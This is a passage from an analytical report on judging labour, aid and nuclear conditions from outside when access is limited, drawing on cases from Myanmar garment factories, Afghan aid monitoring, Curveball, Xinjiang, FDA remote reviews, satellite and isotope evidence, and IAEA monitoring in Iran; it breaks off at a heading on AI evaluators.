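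Hard garbling would offer much less protection in a place like Xinjiang. The system changes only the recorded answer, so anyone listening to the call hears the worker's real one. An app would avoid this only if the authorities could not monitor or search her phone. Garbling also would not hide that she took part. If officials treated the survey as illegal information gathering, which a broad reading of China's Order No. 834 might allow, she could be punished even if she answered "no".

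Garbling also protects workers only if doubt about a record deters punishment. A factory manager might hesitate to punish a worker over a record with a 36 percent chance of being genuine, but a security service that detains people on suspicion might not. In the survey of 1,000 workers, garbling would then endanger the 180 who said "no" and whose answers the system changed. If all workers expected this, they would say "no" or refuse to take part, and the assurer could learn nothing from an estimate near zero.

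An assurer can sometimes interview migrant workers after they have gone home, as Rende Taylor and Shih did. A former employer has less power over them there, though a local recruiter may still be able to retaliate. Their accounts describe the workplace as it was when they left. This doesn't help when workers can't leave the country, or when the authorities can punish the relatives they left behind.

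## Local informants and second-hand monitors

An informant is someone with relevant knowledge who comes forward or whom the assurer seeks out, and who is not part of a sample. One example is a former manager who knows who ordered the second set of books. Another is a union organizer. A worker who is too frightened to answer a survey may still talk to an organizer she has known for years, and the organizer can pass on what she said without naming her. Because informants are not a sample, their accounts can show that a problem exists, if the assurer has good reason to believe them, but not how common it is.

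| Informant | What they can see | What they may gain | What they risk | How an assurer can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions and local NGOs | Complaints from many workers, including those hidden from auditors | Members, funding, support for a campaign | Arrest, a ban, dismissal of members | Speak to the workers themselves; compare payslips and messages |
| Paid local monitors | Deliveries, buildings, numbers of people | Wages and the next contract | Kidnapping, or loss of access to the area | Photos with a location stamp; repeat visits by another team |
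| Exiles | Conditions up to the day they left | Asylum, attention | Punishment of relatives at home | Compare dates and places with records and with people they have never met |
| Insiders | Orders, records and what managers conceal | Revenge, a reward, a clear conscience | Job, freedom or life | Establish how they got each document; find a second insider |

An account can be true even when the informant has a motive for giving it. A union may gain members by exposing a bad employer, but its members also work there and see the conditions first-hand. A monitor who reports missing food may lose his access to the district, so his report is better evidence than a report that the delivery went well.

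### How the Myanmar tracker collects cases

Myanmar's military seized power on February 1, 2021. Garment workers, most of them women, were among the first to join the protests against the coup, and the military declared 16 unions and labor rights organizations illegal. Much of what outsiders have since learned about the factories comes from a database kept by the Business and Human Rights Centre, a nonprofit formerly called the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

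The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Falling out of fashion* (2023) describes how its staff trace allegations of abuse in factories to the brands that buy from them. Staff look for allegations in local and international media and on the Facebook and Twitter accounts of unions and labor leaders, and record only those that name a factory. They then search a public factory directory, import data and suppliers' websites for the factory's buyers. They ask each brand whether it buys from the factory and what it is doing about the abuse, and they publish its answer or note that it did not reply. The people who made the allegation can reply to the brand's answer, and the brand can respond again.

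The staff also check details with partners inside and outside the country "where possible". But the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Myanmar garment worker allegations database* carries a notice that the Centre does not independently verify the allegations. An entry establishes only that somebody publicly accused a named factory, and an assurer who wants to rely on it has to find out who made the accusation and how they knew.

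The brands' answers are a weak check. By February 2023 the Centre had sent 259 requests and received 205 responses, of which 64 described an investigation into the specific case. About a fifth of the responses relied on outside audits, and nearly two thirds of those that brands had commissioned found no violation. One brand, Fristads, reported that a government inspection had disproved a newspaper's allegations about its supplier, but the inspectors worked for a department under military control. At another factory, workers said their supervisors had told them to assure the labor inspectors that "everything was fine".

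### What the latest report found

Business and Human Rights Centre's *Shrinking civic space, rising exploitation*, which the trade press covered in December 2025, counts 665 allegations from the coup to October 2024. They concern 304 factories that had produced for about 187 brands. One allegation can involve several kinds of abuse:

- forced overtime or rising production quotas in 349 cases, or 52 percent;
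- poor health and safety conditions in 297, or 45 percent;
- gender-based violence or harassment in 242, or 36 percent;
- refusal of leave in 233, or 35 percent;
- unfair dismissal in 211, or 32 percent.

Another 110 cases involved the suppression of unions. Workers also said that managers told them to lie to auditors, watched the interviews, and kept pregnant workers, children and day laborers out of sight. In 2023, a union leader had told the Centre about a factory in Hlegu that employed some people on daily verbal contracts, with fewer rights than the permanent staff, and told all of them to stay home when the auditors came. An auditor who samples from the workers present will not meet these day laborers, but a union that hears from them can report the practice.

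Many brands instead consult Workplace Coordinating Committees, which include employer and worker representatives. Of 21 brands that answered the Centre's 2023 survey, 13 consulted these committees and 11 consulted unions in Myanmar. At one factory, workers said the employer had ignored the committee's election results and chosen the representatives itself, so a brand consulting that committee would be hearing from people the employer had picked.

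### Factories nobody reports from

The tracker doesn't record how many factories there are in total, so if 52 percent of the allegations involve overtime or quotas, that doesn't mean 52 percent of factories force people to work late. An assurer also can't treat a factory's absence from the database as evidence of good conditions, because the factory may have no union, no journalist nearby and nobody willing to post its name on Facebook.

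The months after the coup show how misleading an empty record can be. The tracker has nine allegations for March 2021 and none for April or May, but abuses probably went unrecorded in those two months, since the military was already arresting and killing union leaders. The tracker recorded 56 allegations in the first full year and 156 in the second. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *155 incidents of labour rights violations in 213 days* (2024) covers December 2023 to June 2024, when the rate reached about 22 a month, compared with about five in the first year. The Centre's *New research shows high street fashion brands linked with labour rights abuses* gives 108 for a four-month period in 2024, or 27 a month.

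The Centre takes the early rise as evidence that conditions were getting worse. They may have been, but the Centre began monitoring only in July 2022, so it had to find the first year's cases afterwards, when some posts may have disappeared. The late start can't explain the whole increase, because the monthly counts were already higher in early 2022, before monitoring began. Still, it isn't possible to tell from the figures how much of the rise came from more abuse and how much from more reporting.

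Between January 2021 and January 2022, the sportswear company adidas received 574 grievances from workers in Myanmar through a phone app, about ten times the tracker's total for the whole industry in the first year. The two numbers measure different things, since a grievance may be minor and a single allegation may cover thousands of workers, but they fit the Centre's view that its cases are only a fraction of the harm.

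Rankings of brands are even less reliable. Inditex, H&M and Primark had the most allegations in 2023, with 21, 20 and 19. They buy a lot of clothing, and a brand that publishes its supplier list is easier to connect to a factory than one that doesn't. The Centre could not link 61 of its first 212 allegations to any brand.

The tracker is more useful for showing that a practice exists across many factories. When workers at different sites describe managers hiding day laborers from auditors, the similarity is evidence if the accounts arose independently, though some probably did not. The Centre chose the six union leaders and activists it interviewed in 2023 in close consultation with the president of one garment workers' union, so they may know one another and share sources with the tracker. Unions in Myanmar have also called for foreign companies to leave, which gives them a reason to stress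 the worst cases. Workers have a reason to play down problems, since 9 percent of the brands' responses simply announced that the brand would stop buying from the factory.

News coverage adds no independent sources. *Myanmar garment industry accused of operating with ‘near-total impunity’* (Singsit, 2025) takes the 665 cases from the Centre, as does IPS's *Since the Coup, Factory Employers Have Increasingly Worked with the Military* (2026), an interview with the Centre. One detail also changed in the interview. The Centre's report describes a military and police raid in August 2023, followed by threats delivered to workers' homes, whereas the interview describes a very similar case in which the homes were raided.

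### When checking an account exposes the informant

The Centre's request for a response can put workers in danger. After it published one allegation and contacted three brands about it, several of the workers involved were reportedly punished and threatened. The Centre then left those brands out of its 2023 report. A union leader told the Centre that when brands hear of a violation, they phone the factory manager. If the message includes the date, the production line and the words a supervisor used, the manager may work out within minutes who complained.

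Well-known informants can't hide. Myo Myo Aye, who leads the Solidarity Trade Union of Myanmar, was in prison from April to October 2021. Police arrested her again in July 2025 with her daughter and other union members. She had been released by October, but the charges remained and some of the others were still in custody.

An assurer can reduce the danger to an informant by asking them before forwarding anything and by leaving out identifying details, but a vaguer allegation is harder for anyone else to test. Local groups can sometimes do the checking themselves. Linn reports that workers told one member of the Issara Institute's case-sharing network about a manager's sexual harassment, which earlier audits had missed. However, a single leak from a shared database could expose everyone in it. Diepeveen, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *Data sharing and third-party monitoring in humanitarian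 response*, list privacy and security threats among the problems of exchanging such data in Somalia.

### Paid monitors in Afghanistan, Syria and Somalia

Aid agencies have long paid local people to look at places their own staff can't reach, a practice known as third-party monitoring. The agency hires a firm or NGO, which sends field monitors to check, for example, whether a partner organization delivered the food it was paid to deliver. For *The use of third-party monitoring in insecure contexts*, Sagmeister, Steets and colleagues (2016) interviewed staff of 34 agencies that used such monitors, 15 organizations that supplied them and four donors. The researchers worked in Afghanistan and in Turkey, the base for much of the aid to Syria, and relied mainly on documents for Somalia.

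Most agencies in Afghanistan scored the credibility of the monitors' data between 5 and 7 out of 10, and the average in the Syria operation was 7. These scores are customers' opinions, and the study reports no repeat measurements like those in Gujarat, so they cannot establish an error rate. Almost all the agencies had frequently found irregularities, including data from areas the monitors had not visited.

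The agencies trusted monitors most to count things, such as sacks of food or the people who received them, and to confirm that a building existed. They trusted interviews less, where translation caused errors and monitors often knew little about sampling. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Third Party Monitoring in Volatile Environments* likewise concludes that such monitoring can reveal little about a project's effects or their causes. But it cites the research program that includes the study by Sagmeister and colleagues, so the two count as one source.

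The monitors with the best access are often the least independent. They can travel safely because they know the people in the area, but there are some signs that better-connected monitors are less willing to report corruption. An NGO in Syria found that its own monitors had become biased as they got to know the bakery owners who received its flour. It considered hiring outside monitors instead, but they would probably have grown close to the owners too. In Somalia, some monitoring firms rely on another organization for the fieldwork, so an agency in Nairobi may receive a third-hand account without knowing it.

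Agencies have found ways to catch invented visits. The World Food Programme, which at its peak in 2012 had 143 such monitors in Afghanistan, made random checks to confirm that they had gone where they were sent. Other agencies asked for location-stamped photos of the monitor on site, or sent several teams and compared their findings. A stamped photo proves that the monitor was there but not that his report is truthful. Carrying a GPS device can also be dangerous in a war.

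The arrangement also moves the danger from the agency's staff to the monitors. All but one of the monitoring organizations interviewed had experienced kidnappings, killings or threats of them against their field workers. Only one of the agencies that hired them took responsibility for the monitors' security, and most monitors reportedly had no security training. Competition for contracts makes it hard to refuse a trip. One interviewee said, "We never say, 'No, it is too dangerous'." This is unfair to the monitors and weakens the evidence, because someone who can't refuse a dangerous trip has a strong reason to fill in the form without going.

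The monitoring problem grew worse after the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021. *A Broken Aid System* (2025), a report by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), found that the Taliban decided which NGOs could operate and pressed them to hire Taliban-affiliated people and companies. Aid organizations had a reason to hide aid diversion because they could lose their funding if they admitted it. SIGAR relied heavily on interviews with almost 90 people, most of them anonymous. The Taliban denied the allegations, and Reuters could not confirm them (*Taliban use force to divert international aid, US watchdog says*, 2025).

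One of those sources worked for an Afghan NGO and had documented food going to a Taliban training camp. The Taliban captured him, but he escaped and spoke to SIGAR while on the run. SIGAR was later told that the Taliban had recaptured and killed him, but could not confirm this. Reuters reported the killing as fact and described only the killers' identity as unconfirmed. SIGAR's report recommends unrestricted visits or third-party monitors if US aid resumes. By then, however, the United States had ended both its aid to Afghanistan and its monitoring contracts there, according to USAID's inspector general (USAID OIG, 2025).

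### Curveball

United Nations weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In the meantime, Western governments had to depend largely on exiles and satellites for information about Iraq's weapons. In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer applied for asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that he had helped build laboratories on trucks for making biological weapons. The Americans knew him as "Curveball". The Germans kept him largely away from American officers, who worked from reports of his interviews.

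The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on what Curveball said. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies said in a joint estimate that Iraq had mobile plants for producing biological weapons. The following February, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about an eyewitness and three other sources. The eyewitness was Curveball. Another source was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn his report, and the people who needed the warning did not receive it. The other two had supplied much less detail.

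With the likelihood ratio of 4 used earlier, four independent sources would raise a 10 percent probability to about 97 percent, but one would raise it only to 31 percent.

Analysts had chances to find the error before the invasion. Satellite images showed a wall where Curveball had said the trucks drove in and out, but some analysts thought Iraq might have built it to deceive them, so they didn't count the images against his story. UN inspectors visited the site three days after Powell's speech and found nothing to support his account. After the invasion, American investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job at the site in 1995, about when he claimed the secret work had begun. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004, and in 2011 he told The Guardian that he had lied.

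The US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report blamed "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on old ones without carrying the doubts forward, so each estimate looked more certain than the evidence justified. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that virtually all the intelligence on mobile laboratories came from Curveball, and that he was a fabricator. It criticized the Defense Intelligence Agency for passing on his claims without vetting him, and CIA officials for failing to ensure that Powell learned of the doubts about him. Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but neither examined how politicians had used the intelligence.

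Curveball wanted asylum, and nobody outside Iraq could check the information he offered. The agencies should have given his story less weight for that reason. But many honest exiles also want asylum, and a rule against believing them would have excluded good evidence. The agencies' worse mistake was losing track of how many people they were relying on.

### How the UN judged Xinjiang from outside

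UN human rights investigators often can't enter the country they are investigating. They commonly ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened, meaning enough reliable and consistent information to persuade a reasonably careful person. This is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and it lets investigators conclude that there was a pattern of abuse without proving any one person's guilt.

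The UN human rights office applied the standard in its assessment of Xinjiang, published on August 31, 2022. It had sought access to the region for several years. The High Commissioner, Michelle Bachelet, visited two cities in Xinjiang during a trip to China that May, but said the trip was not an investigation. Her office interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in the region since 2016. It compared their accounts with Chinese laws, official statistics, satellite images and leaked police documents.

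China's own documents were important because exiles hostile to the government could not have influenced them. An official policy requiring local authorities to detain people for wearing a veil supports a former detainee's account of being detained for that reason. The interviews could show what happened inside the facilities, which a law or satellite image could not. But interviews with forty people can't establish how many others the government detained, and the office gave no total of its own.

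It also matched the strength of its wording to the evidence. It found a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention, at least from 2017 to 2019, and called the allegations of torture credible. It concluded only that there were indications that the government's labor programs, which concern buyers most, might involve coercion. It judged that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

China's reply, which the office published with the assessment, was longer than the assessment. The government said the office had relied on lies by "anti-China forces" and had presumed China guilty. It described the facilities as training centers to counter terrorism and extremism, and said all their students had graduated by the end of 2019. It also denied any forced labor.

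The government's objection to the interviewees had some merit, since people who have fled a country are more likely than others to have suffered there. But this bias mainly affects estimates of how many people were detained. It does much less to explain why people interviewed separately gave matching accounts, or why official documents supported them. The government also controlled access to the region, so outsiders could not check its denial.

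## Remote records and physical traces

The UN human rights office could compare what former detainees told it with satellite images and official documents. Such evidence doesn't depend on whether frightened people are willing to talk, and an assurer can sometimes collect it without asking the inspected party. But it seldom directly shows what the assurer wants to know. A customs entry shows that goods were shipped, and a satellite image shows the roof of a building, but the assurer has to infer what happens inside.

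| Evidence | What it measures | What the assurer must infer | How someone can fake it or cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and records from the site | What managers show or send | Conditions off camera; whether the records are genuine | Tidying up, forgery, refusal |
| Trade and company records | Shipments, owners, addresses | Which input went into which product | Shell companies, false descriptions, closed databases |
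| Tracking signals and satellite images | Positions, buildings, visible activity | How employers treat the people there | Switching off a transmitter; hiding the activity indoors |
| Isotope and DNA tests | Chemistry of a fiber, or a tag on it | Where the plant grew | Blending, swapped samples, no reference cotton |

### Factory tours by phone

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many brands replaced factory visits with video calls. Ewen and Nace surveyed 12 multinational buyers and manufacturers about their supply chains in Asia and the Pacific for *Covid-19 & Social Audits* (2022). Auditors typically questioned managers over Zoom, Teams or WeChat. Some also sent the manager a route map and watched live video as the manager walked past the fire exits and work stations.

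A route map limits what the manager can leave out of a video tour, but the manager still holds the camera. One company could not see where the security guards and cleaners lived. Others lost the picture where the Wi-Fi was weak, and an auditor in another country can't easily tell whether the connection failed or the manager didn't want to show the room. Surprise visits also became rare, because factories could cite Covid rules to turn auditors away and a video tour needs an appointment.

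Few of these audits included workers. When auditors interviewed workers by video, the factory's management had set up the camera. One company that used Apprise, the survey app described earlier, asked managers to give workers the access code, which gave management control over access to the survey.

The companies disagreed about how well this worked. One called it mostly "very successful and smooth", while another accepted remote audits as a temporary substitute but still required a visit later. Several said they would otherwise have had no information. These are opinions, and they come from a paper that also promotes Apprise. To measure an error rate, someone would have had to visit the same factories unannounced soon after the calls, which was rarely possible at the time.

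A video tour is most useful for checking facts that are visible during the tour. For example, an auditor can ask the manager to push open a fire door that wasn't on the route map. The video won't show whether the door was locked the day before, or whether the factory paid for last month's overtime.

### Drug factories without inspectors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lost access to foreign factories at the same time, but it had legal powers that social auditors lack. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Drug Safety* (2022) that the FDA made three foreign inspections between March and October 1, 2020, compared with more than 600 over the same months in each of the two previous years.

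In fiscal year 2020, the FDA sent factories in 36 countries more than 310 requests for written records in place of routine inspections, according to the regulatory-affairs society RAPS. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) counts nearly 600 remote records reviews in fiscal year 2021, about half of them at foreign factories. Before the pandemic, the FDA had used these reviews for only ten factories, in places with travel warnings.

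US law has let the FDA demand such records since 2012. If a manufacturer doesn't answer, or answers inadequately, the FDA can send it a warning letter or stop its products at the border, even without knowing what the manufacturer is hiding.

Requests worked best when they were narrow. After the FDA found toxic methanol in hand sanitizer, it sent about 700 requests to find out whether manufacturers were testing for contaminants and following its guidance. A manufacturer that had never tested would have had to forge results or admit that it had none. The FDA sent about 170 more requests to makers of liquid medicines after contaminated products abroad were linked to over 300 deaths, mainly of young children.

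Broader requests caused more trouble. Three of the ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed said factories had sent the wrong documents. A phone call might have cleared up the confusion, but FDA officials believed it would turn a mandatory records review into what the agency calls a "remote interactive evaluation", a voluntary assessment by live video, screen-sharing or teleconference.

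The FDA conducted only nine of these remote evaluations from 2021 to 2023. All nine concerned a pending drug application or emergency authorization, so the factory had something to gain by cooperating. FDA officials said investigators could see only what the factory chose to show them. The FDA can take action if a manager refuses to let an investigator photograph a machine during a visit, but not if the manager refuses to turn the camera toward the same machine during a video tour. In three successive budget requests, the agency asked for the power to compel these evaluations.

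All ten FDA investigators GAO interviewed preferred in-person inspections, except in limited cases such as an application from a factory with a good record. Ten people are too few to represent the whole workforce, but they held this preference even though the FDA lists travel among the main reasons investigators quit. Of the seven foreign regulators GAO also interviewed, six had used video evaluations, and all six used them less when travel resumed.

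The FDA's inspection results suggest what may have gone unnoticed, though none of this gives an error rate. In fiscal year 2019, about 13 percent of the agency's 1,671 inspections, or roughly 220, found problems serious enough for official action. In 2021 the share rose to 30 percent, probably because the FDA concentrated on factories it already suspected. But it carried out only 365 inspections that year, so the number of serious cases fell by about half, to about 110. It isn't clear how many of the missing cases the records reviews caught.

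The inspections the FDA gave up also had weaknesses. The agency had given foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice and relied on translators the factories supplied. In March 2022, the FDA began a trial of unannounced visits in India and China. By May 2024, it had started 94 in India but only 16 in China. Officials attributed the slow pace in China to travel restrictions, a new visa process and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security.

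The FDA has more confidence in inspections by other regulators, since an inspector has physically entered the factory. It has determined that inspections by certain European authorities are equivalent to its own, according to GAO, and in fiscal year 2023 it accepted almost 200 of their reports on factories in their own countries instead of visiting. But the report has to cover the production lines that supply America, and factories in China and India are more likely than European ones to make drugs for Europe and America on separate lines.

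### Customs records and company registries

An auditor who distrusts what a factory sends can look for records that someone else keeps. A bill of lading is a carrier's receipt for cargo that usually lists the sender, recipient, goods and ports. Customs declarations add the value of the goods and their declared country of origin. Company registries list owners and directors.

Mapping companies such as Altana link these records to trace supply chains. If a spinner ships yarn to a weaving mill, and the mill ships fabric to a shirtmaker, the shirts may contain the spinner's yarn. US customs selected Altana's platform in 2025 for a trial of a "product passport", according to Steptoe.

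Trade records seldom prove that the shirts contain yarn made with forced labor, because a mill mixes yarn from many suppliers. Suppose a mill buys 1,000 tonnes of yarn, 200 of them from a spinner that uses forced labor. If a customer buys 100 tonnes of the mill's fabric, that fabric could contain none of the suspect yarn or be made entirely from it. A customer who buys 900 tonnes must have received at least 100 tonnes of the suspect yarn, ignoring waste, because only 800 tonnes came from other spinners. Most customers buy too little for this calculation to give a minimum above zero, so the records establish only that they could have received the yarn. That may be enough for a customs officer to ask for production records, but an assurer can't conclude that the shirts are tainted.

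The mapped links can also be wrong. Two Chinese companies may have names that look the same in Latin letters, or a bill of lading may name a freight company instead of the manufacturer. A supplier that wants to hide can sell through a shell company or describe its goods vaguely. An outsider can't readily measure how often the links are wrong, because checking one would require the factory's own purchase and production records.

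Domestic trade is a larger gap, because cotton that travels from Xinjiang to a spinner in eastern China crosses no border and so doesn't appear in foreign customs data. A company registry can help by showing that the same person owns both the farm and the spinner. But in 2023 three Chinese data companies, Wind Information, Qichacha and TianYanCha, restricted foreign access to registry data, including shareholdings and who ultimately controls a company. Steptoe attributes the restrictions to requirements from China's internet regulator.

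Buyers can fill some gaps by adding their own supplier lists and purchase orders to the map. However, a buyer's Chinese subsidiary now breaks the August 2026 ban if it uploads that information to Altana, and some transfers of data out of China need a government security assessment regardless of who receives the data. The most detailed maps therefore depend partly on cooperation.

### Predicting forced labor at sea

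Many fishing vessels broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to avoid collisions. Satellites and shore receivers can pick up the signals. McDonald and colleagues used these signals in their 2021 PNAS paper, *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor in the world's fishing fleet*.

Researchers trained a computer model on vessels with reported cases of forced labor, then used it to find others that behaved similarly, for example by staying far from port and fishing for more hours a day. The model rated between 14 and 26 percent of about 16,000 longliners, trawlers and squid-fishing vessels as high-risk. Between 57,000 and 100,000 people worked on the high-risk vessels.

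In validation, the model flagged about 92 percent of the reported cases. Nobody had a comparable list of vessels known to be free of forced labor, so the researchers couldn't directly measure how often it flagged such vessels by mistake. That error rate greatly affects how much weight a flag deserves as evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 vessels use forced labor and the model flags 92 of them. If it flags 140 vessels in all, 66 percent of those flagged use forced labor, but if it flags 260, only 35 percent do. The likelihood ratio is about 17 in the first case and 5 in the second, and both depend on the invented figure of 100.

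Swartz and colleagues replied in the same journal that profiling vessels from AIS data fell short as a "proof of concept" for identifying forced labor. Vessels that fish in distant waters stay away from port for a long time whether or not their crews are free to leave. The reported cases may also come mostly from fleets that journalists and campaigners had chosen to investigate, so a model trained on those cases could partly be learning to recognize those fleets.

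A later study partly measured false alarms. *Towards a responsible machine learning approach to identify forced labor in fisheries* (2023), by Joo and colleagues, used vessels certified for decent working conditions as its examples of vessels without forced labor. The model correctly classified 98 percent of these vessels and 89 percent of the reported cases, though it did worse on trawlers. It therefore flagged reported cases at about 45 times the rate of certified vessels. The ratio is probably lower when reported cases are compared with honest vessels that lack a certificate, because owners who seek certification may also fish in different places and return to port more often. Certification can also be wrong, as the factory audits showed.

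A model like this can help port inspectors decide which vessels to board first, but it can't support a public accusation against a particular captain. A captain who knows the warning signs can also imitate the behavior of an innocent vessel, switch off the transmitter or broadcast a false identity.

Governments can also cut off access to the signals. After two Chinese data laws took effect in late 2021, Chinese providers stopped selling foreign customers the signals collected by receivers on shore, which caused the loss of coverage in Chinese waters mentioned earlier. Satellites still receive some signals there, but a vessel that seems to vanish near the Chinese coast may have sailed beyond the remaining coverage. An analyst who counts every gap as suspicious will therefore make more false accusations than before.

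### Brick kilns from above

South Asia's brick industry is known for debt bondage, in which workers must work to repay an advance. Its kilns are large, have distinctive shapes and stand in the open, so researchers can find them in satellite images. In *Slavery from Space*, Boyd and colleagues (2018) used a sample of these images to estimate that there were 55,387 kilns across the "Brick Belt", which stretches from Pakistan through northern India and Nepal to Bangladesh.

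In *Scalable deep learning to identify brick kilns and aid regulatory capacity*, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a model to find every brick kiln in Bangladesh. Its precision was 88.7 percent, so about one in nine sites it identified as a kiln was something else. A person can correct many such mistakes by looking at a sharper image.

These error rates are for detecting kilns, not bonded labor. A kiln that holds workers for a debt can look the same from space as one that pays them weekly. If 30 percent of kilns used bonded labor, a newly found kiln would still have a 30 percent chance of using it.

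The same image can be almost conclusive evidence of a different violation. Lee and colleagues found that 77 percent of the kilns stood illegally within one kilometer of a school, which an inspector can establish from the two locations alone. For labor conditions, the map is useful as a sampling frame. An assurer can pick kilns from it at random and send local interviewers, who would otherwise tend to visit kilns near a road or ones that a campaign group already knew about.

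### Isotope and DNA tests of cotton

An isotope test measures chemical traces of the place where cotton grew. Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in weight. The proportions of heavy and light hydrogen and oxygen isotopes in rainwater vary with temperature, altitude and distance from the sea, and a cotton plant uses that water to make its fibers. Irrigation and soil also affect the result.

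Laboratories express the proportion as a difference from an international standard, in parts per thousand:

δ = (R<sub>sample</sub> / R<sub>standard</sub> − 1) × 1,000

Here *R* is the amount of the heavy isotope divided by the amount of the light one. A value of −30 means that the sample's ratio is 3 percent below the standard's. The laboratory compares the sample's values, usually for several elements, with those of reference cotton from known fields. It can then report that the sample is "consistent with" a region. This is weaker than saying that the cotton came from there, because another region, perhaps one the laboratory has never sampled, may have similar values.

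Blending makes the comparison harder. Suppose cotton has an average hydrogen value of −30 in region A and −60 in region B, and most samples fall within 10 points of their region's average. A yarn with 80 percent A and 20 percent B will measure about −36, which is within the usual range for A, so the test won't detect the cotton from B. An equal blend will measure about −45, which matches neither region but might match a third region that supplied none of the cotton. Testing more elements helps, but small shares of a banned cotton will remain difficult to detect, so a negative result can't show that a garment contains none.

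The comparison also depends on access, because someone has to keep collecting reference cotton from the fields, since values shift with the weather. A laboratory outside China can test shirts for years with the Xinjiang samples it already has, but it will have difficulty replacing them.

Testing cotton's own DNA can distinguish species, such as upland cotton from the more expensive Pima, but it reveals little about where the plant grew, and bleaching and dyeing can destroy the DNA. Applied DNA Sciences developed artificial DNA tags that producers add to cotton and laboratories later test for. Finding the tag shows that tagged cotton is present, but someone may have mixed in untagged cotton afterwards. Textalks' *China sanctions six US traceability and due-diligence groups* (2026) describes an earlier collaboration in which Applied DNA Sciences combined its DNA methods with isotope analysis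 by a business of Stratum Reservoir. The two methods can complement each other because the tag traces a batch and the isotopes separately indicate its origin.

Reuters reported in 2023 that 13 of 86 isotope tests for US customs, or 15 percent, were consistent with Xinjiang cotton. The following year, Applied DNA and Stratum Reservoir, which sold such tests, said they had found traces of it in 19 percent of the merchandise they sampled. Estimating the share of clothing that contains Xinjiang cotton from either percentage requires the test's error rates. If a test caught every garment containing the cotton but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, a positive rate of 15 percent would mean that about 10.5 percent of the garments contained it, and nearly a third of the positive results would be false.

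Even a perfect test would show only where goods came from. That is enough for US customs officers, because US law presumes that goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labor, but an assurer needs other evidence to reach a conclusion about working conditions.

### Iran and continuity of knowledge

Remote records are often most useful as a series, and a gap can weaken every later record. Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for being able to vouch that an earlier measurement still holds, because seals, cameras and repeated visits would have revealed any change. If they weigh a container of uranium, seal it and film it without interruption, they don't need to weigh it again a month later, but if the camera stops, they know only what it held on the last day of filming.

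The effect of losing access depends on whether inspectors can repeat the measurement later. They can reweigh uranium if they can find it, but they can't go back and watch what a workshop produced. Suppose they count 500 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, then lose their cameras for a year and count 500 again. The workshop may have made none in the meantime, or it may have made 200 and sent them elsewhere. Similarly, a factory auditor who returns after a year can count the workers but not the hours they worked while she was away.

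The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Iran agreed that monitoring equipment would keep running from February 2021 and that the recordings would stay in storage, so that inspectors could later reconstruct what had happened (IAEA, 2022). In June 2022, at Iran's request, the agency removed 27 cameras and other monitors that it had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal.

Some of the recordings had already been lost. IAEA (2022) acknowledged that month that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows, since February 2021. It could still check any future Iranian declaration against the remaining data, but this is a weaker test because a false declaration would pass if it contradicted nothing that had survived. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that even with the stored data, "considerable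 challenges would remain" in confirming Iran's inventory of centrifuges and heavy water (quoted in The Jewish Press, 2022).

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) continued to visit Iran's main nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that shortly before Israel and the United States bombed several of these sites in June 2025, the agency confirmed that all of Iran's enrichment activities remained under IAEA safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting. According to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, the agency withdrew its inspectors that month for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

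Iran later let inspectors into undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. The agency also asked for a "special report" on the location and condition of the nuclear material, which Iran's safeguards agreement requires after such an event. The agency considers it indispensable for giving any assurance, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* explains. The report would be Iran's own account, but it would give inspectors a list of places and quantities to test. By June 2026, the agency had gone nearly a year without verifying the enriched uranium, which it described as "long overdue" under standard practice, according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*

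In its latest report (November 13, 2026), the agency acknowledges that it can't rule out that Iran has moved declared material out of its civilian program. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) gives the unverified amounts as 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Tabnak correctly notes that the agency's inability to verify the material does not prove Iran diverted it.

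The agency has no baseline for a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched uranium remained near there.

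In October, he said there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. With no inspectors at the bombed sites, he must have based that judgment on evidence from outside them. Such evidence can reveal construction work but is much less likely to show whether a container still holds its uranium.

Iran argues that normal inspections can't resume while the United States threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to readmit the inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). If inspectors return and find 400 kilograms of the highly enriched uranium, they will still have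 to establish whether the bombs destroyed the other 40.9 kilograms or someone moved it.

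## What AI evaluators can see and what they lose

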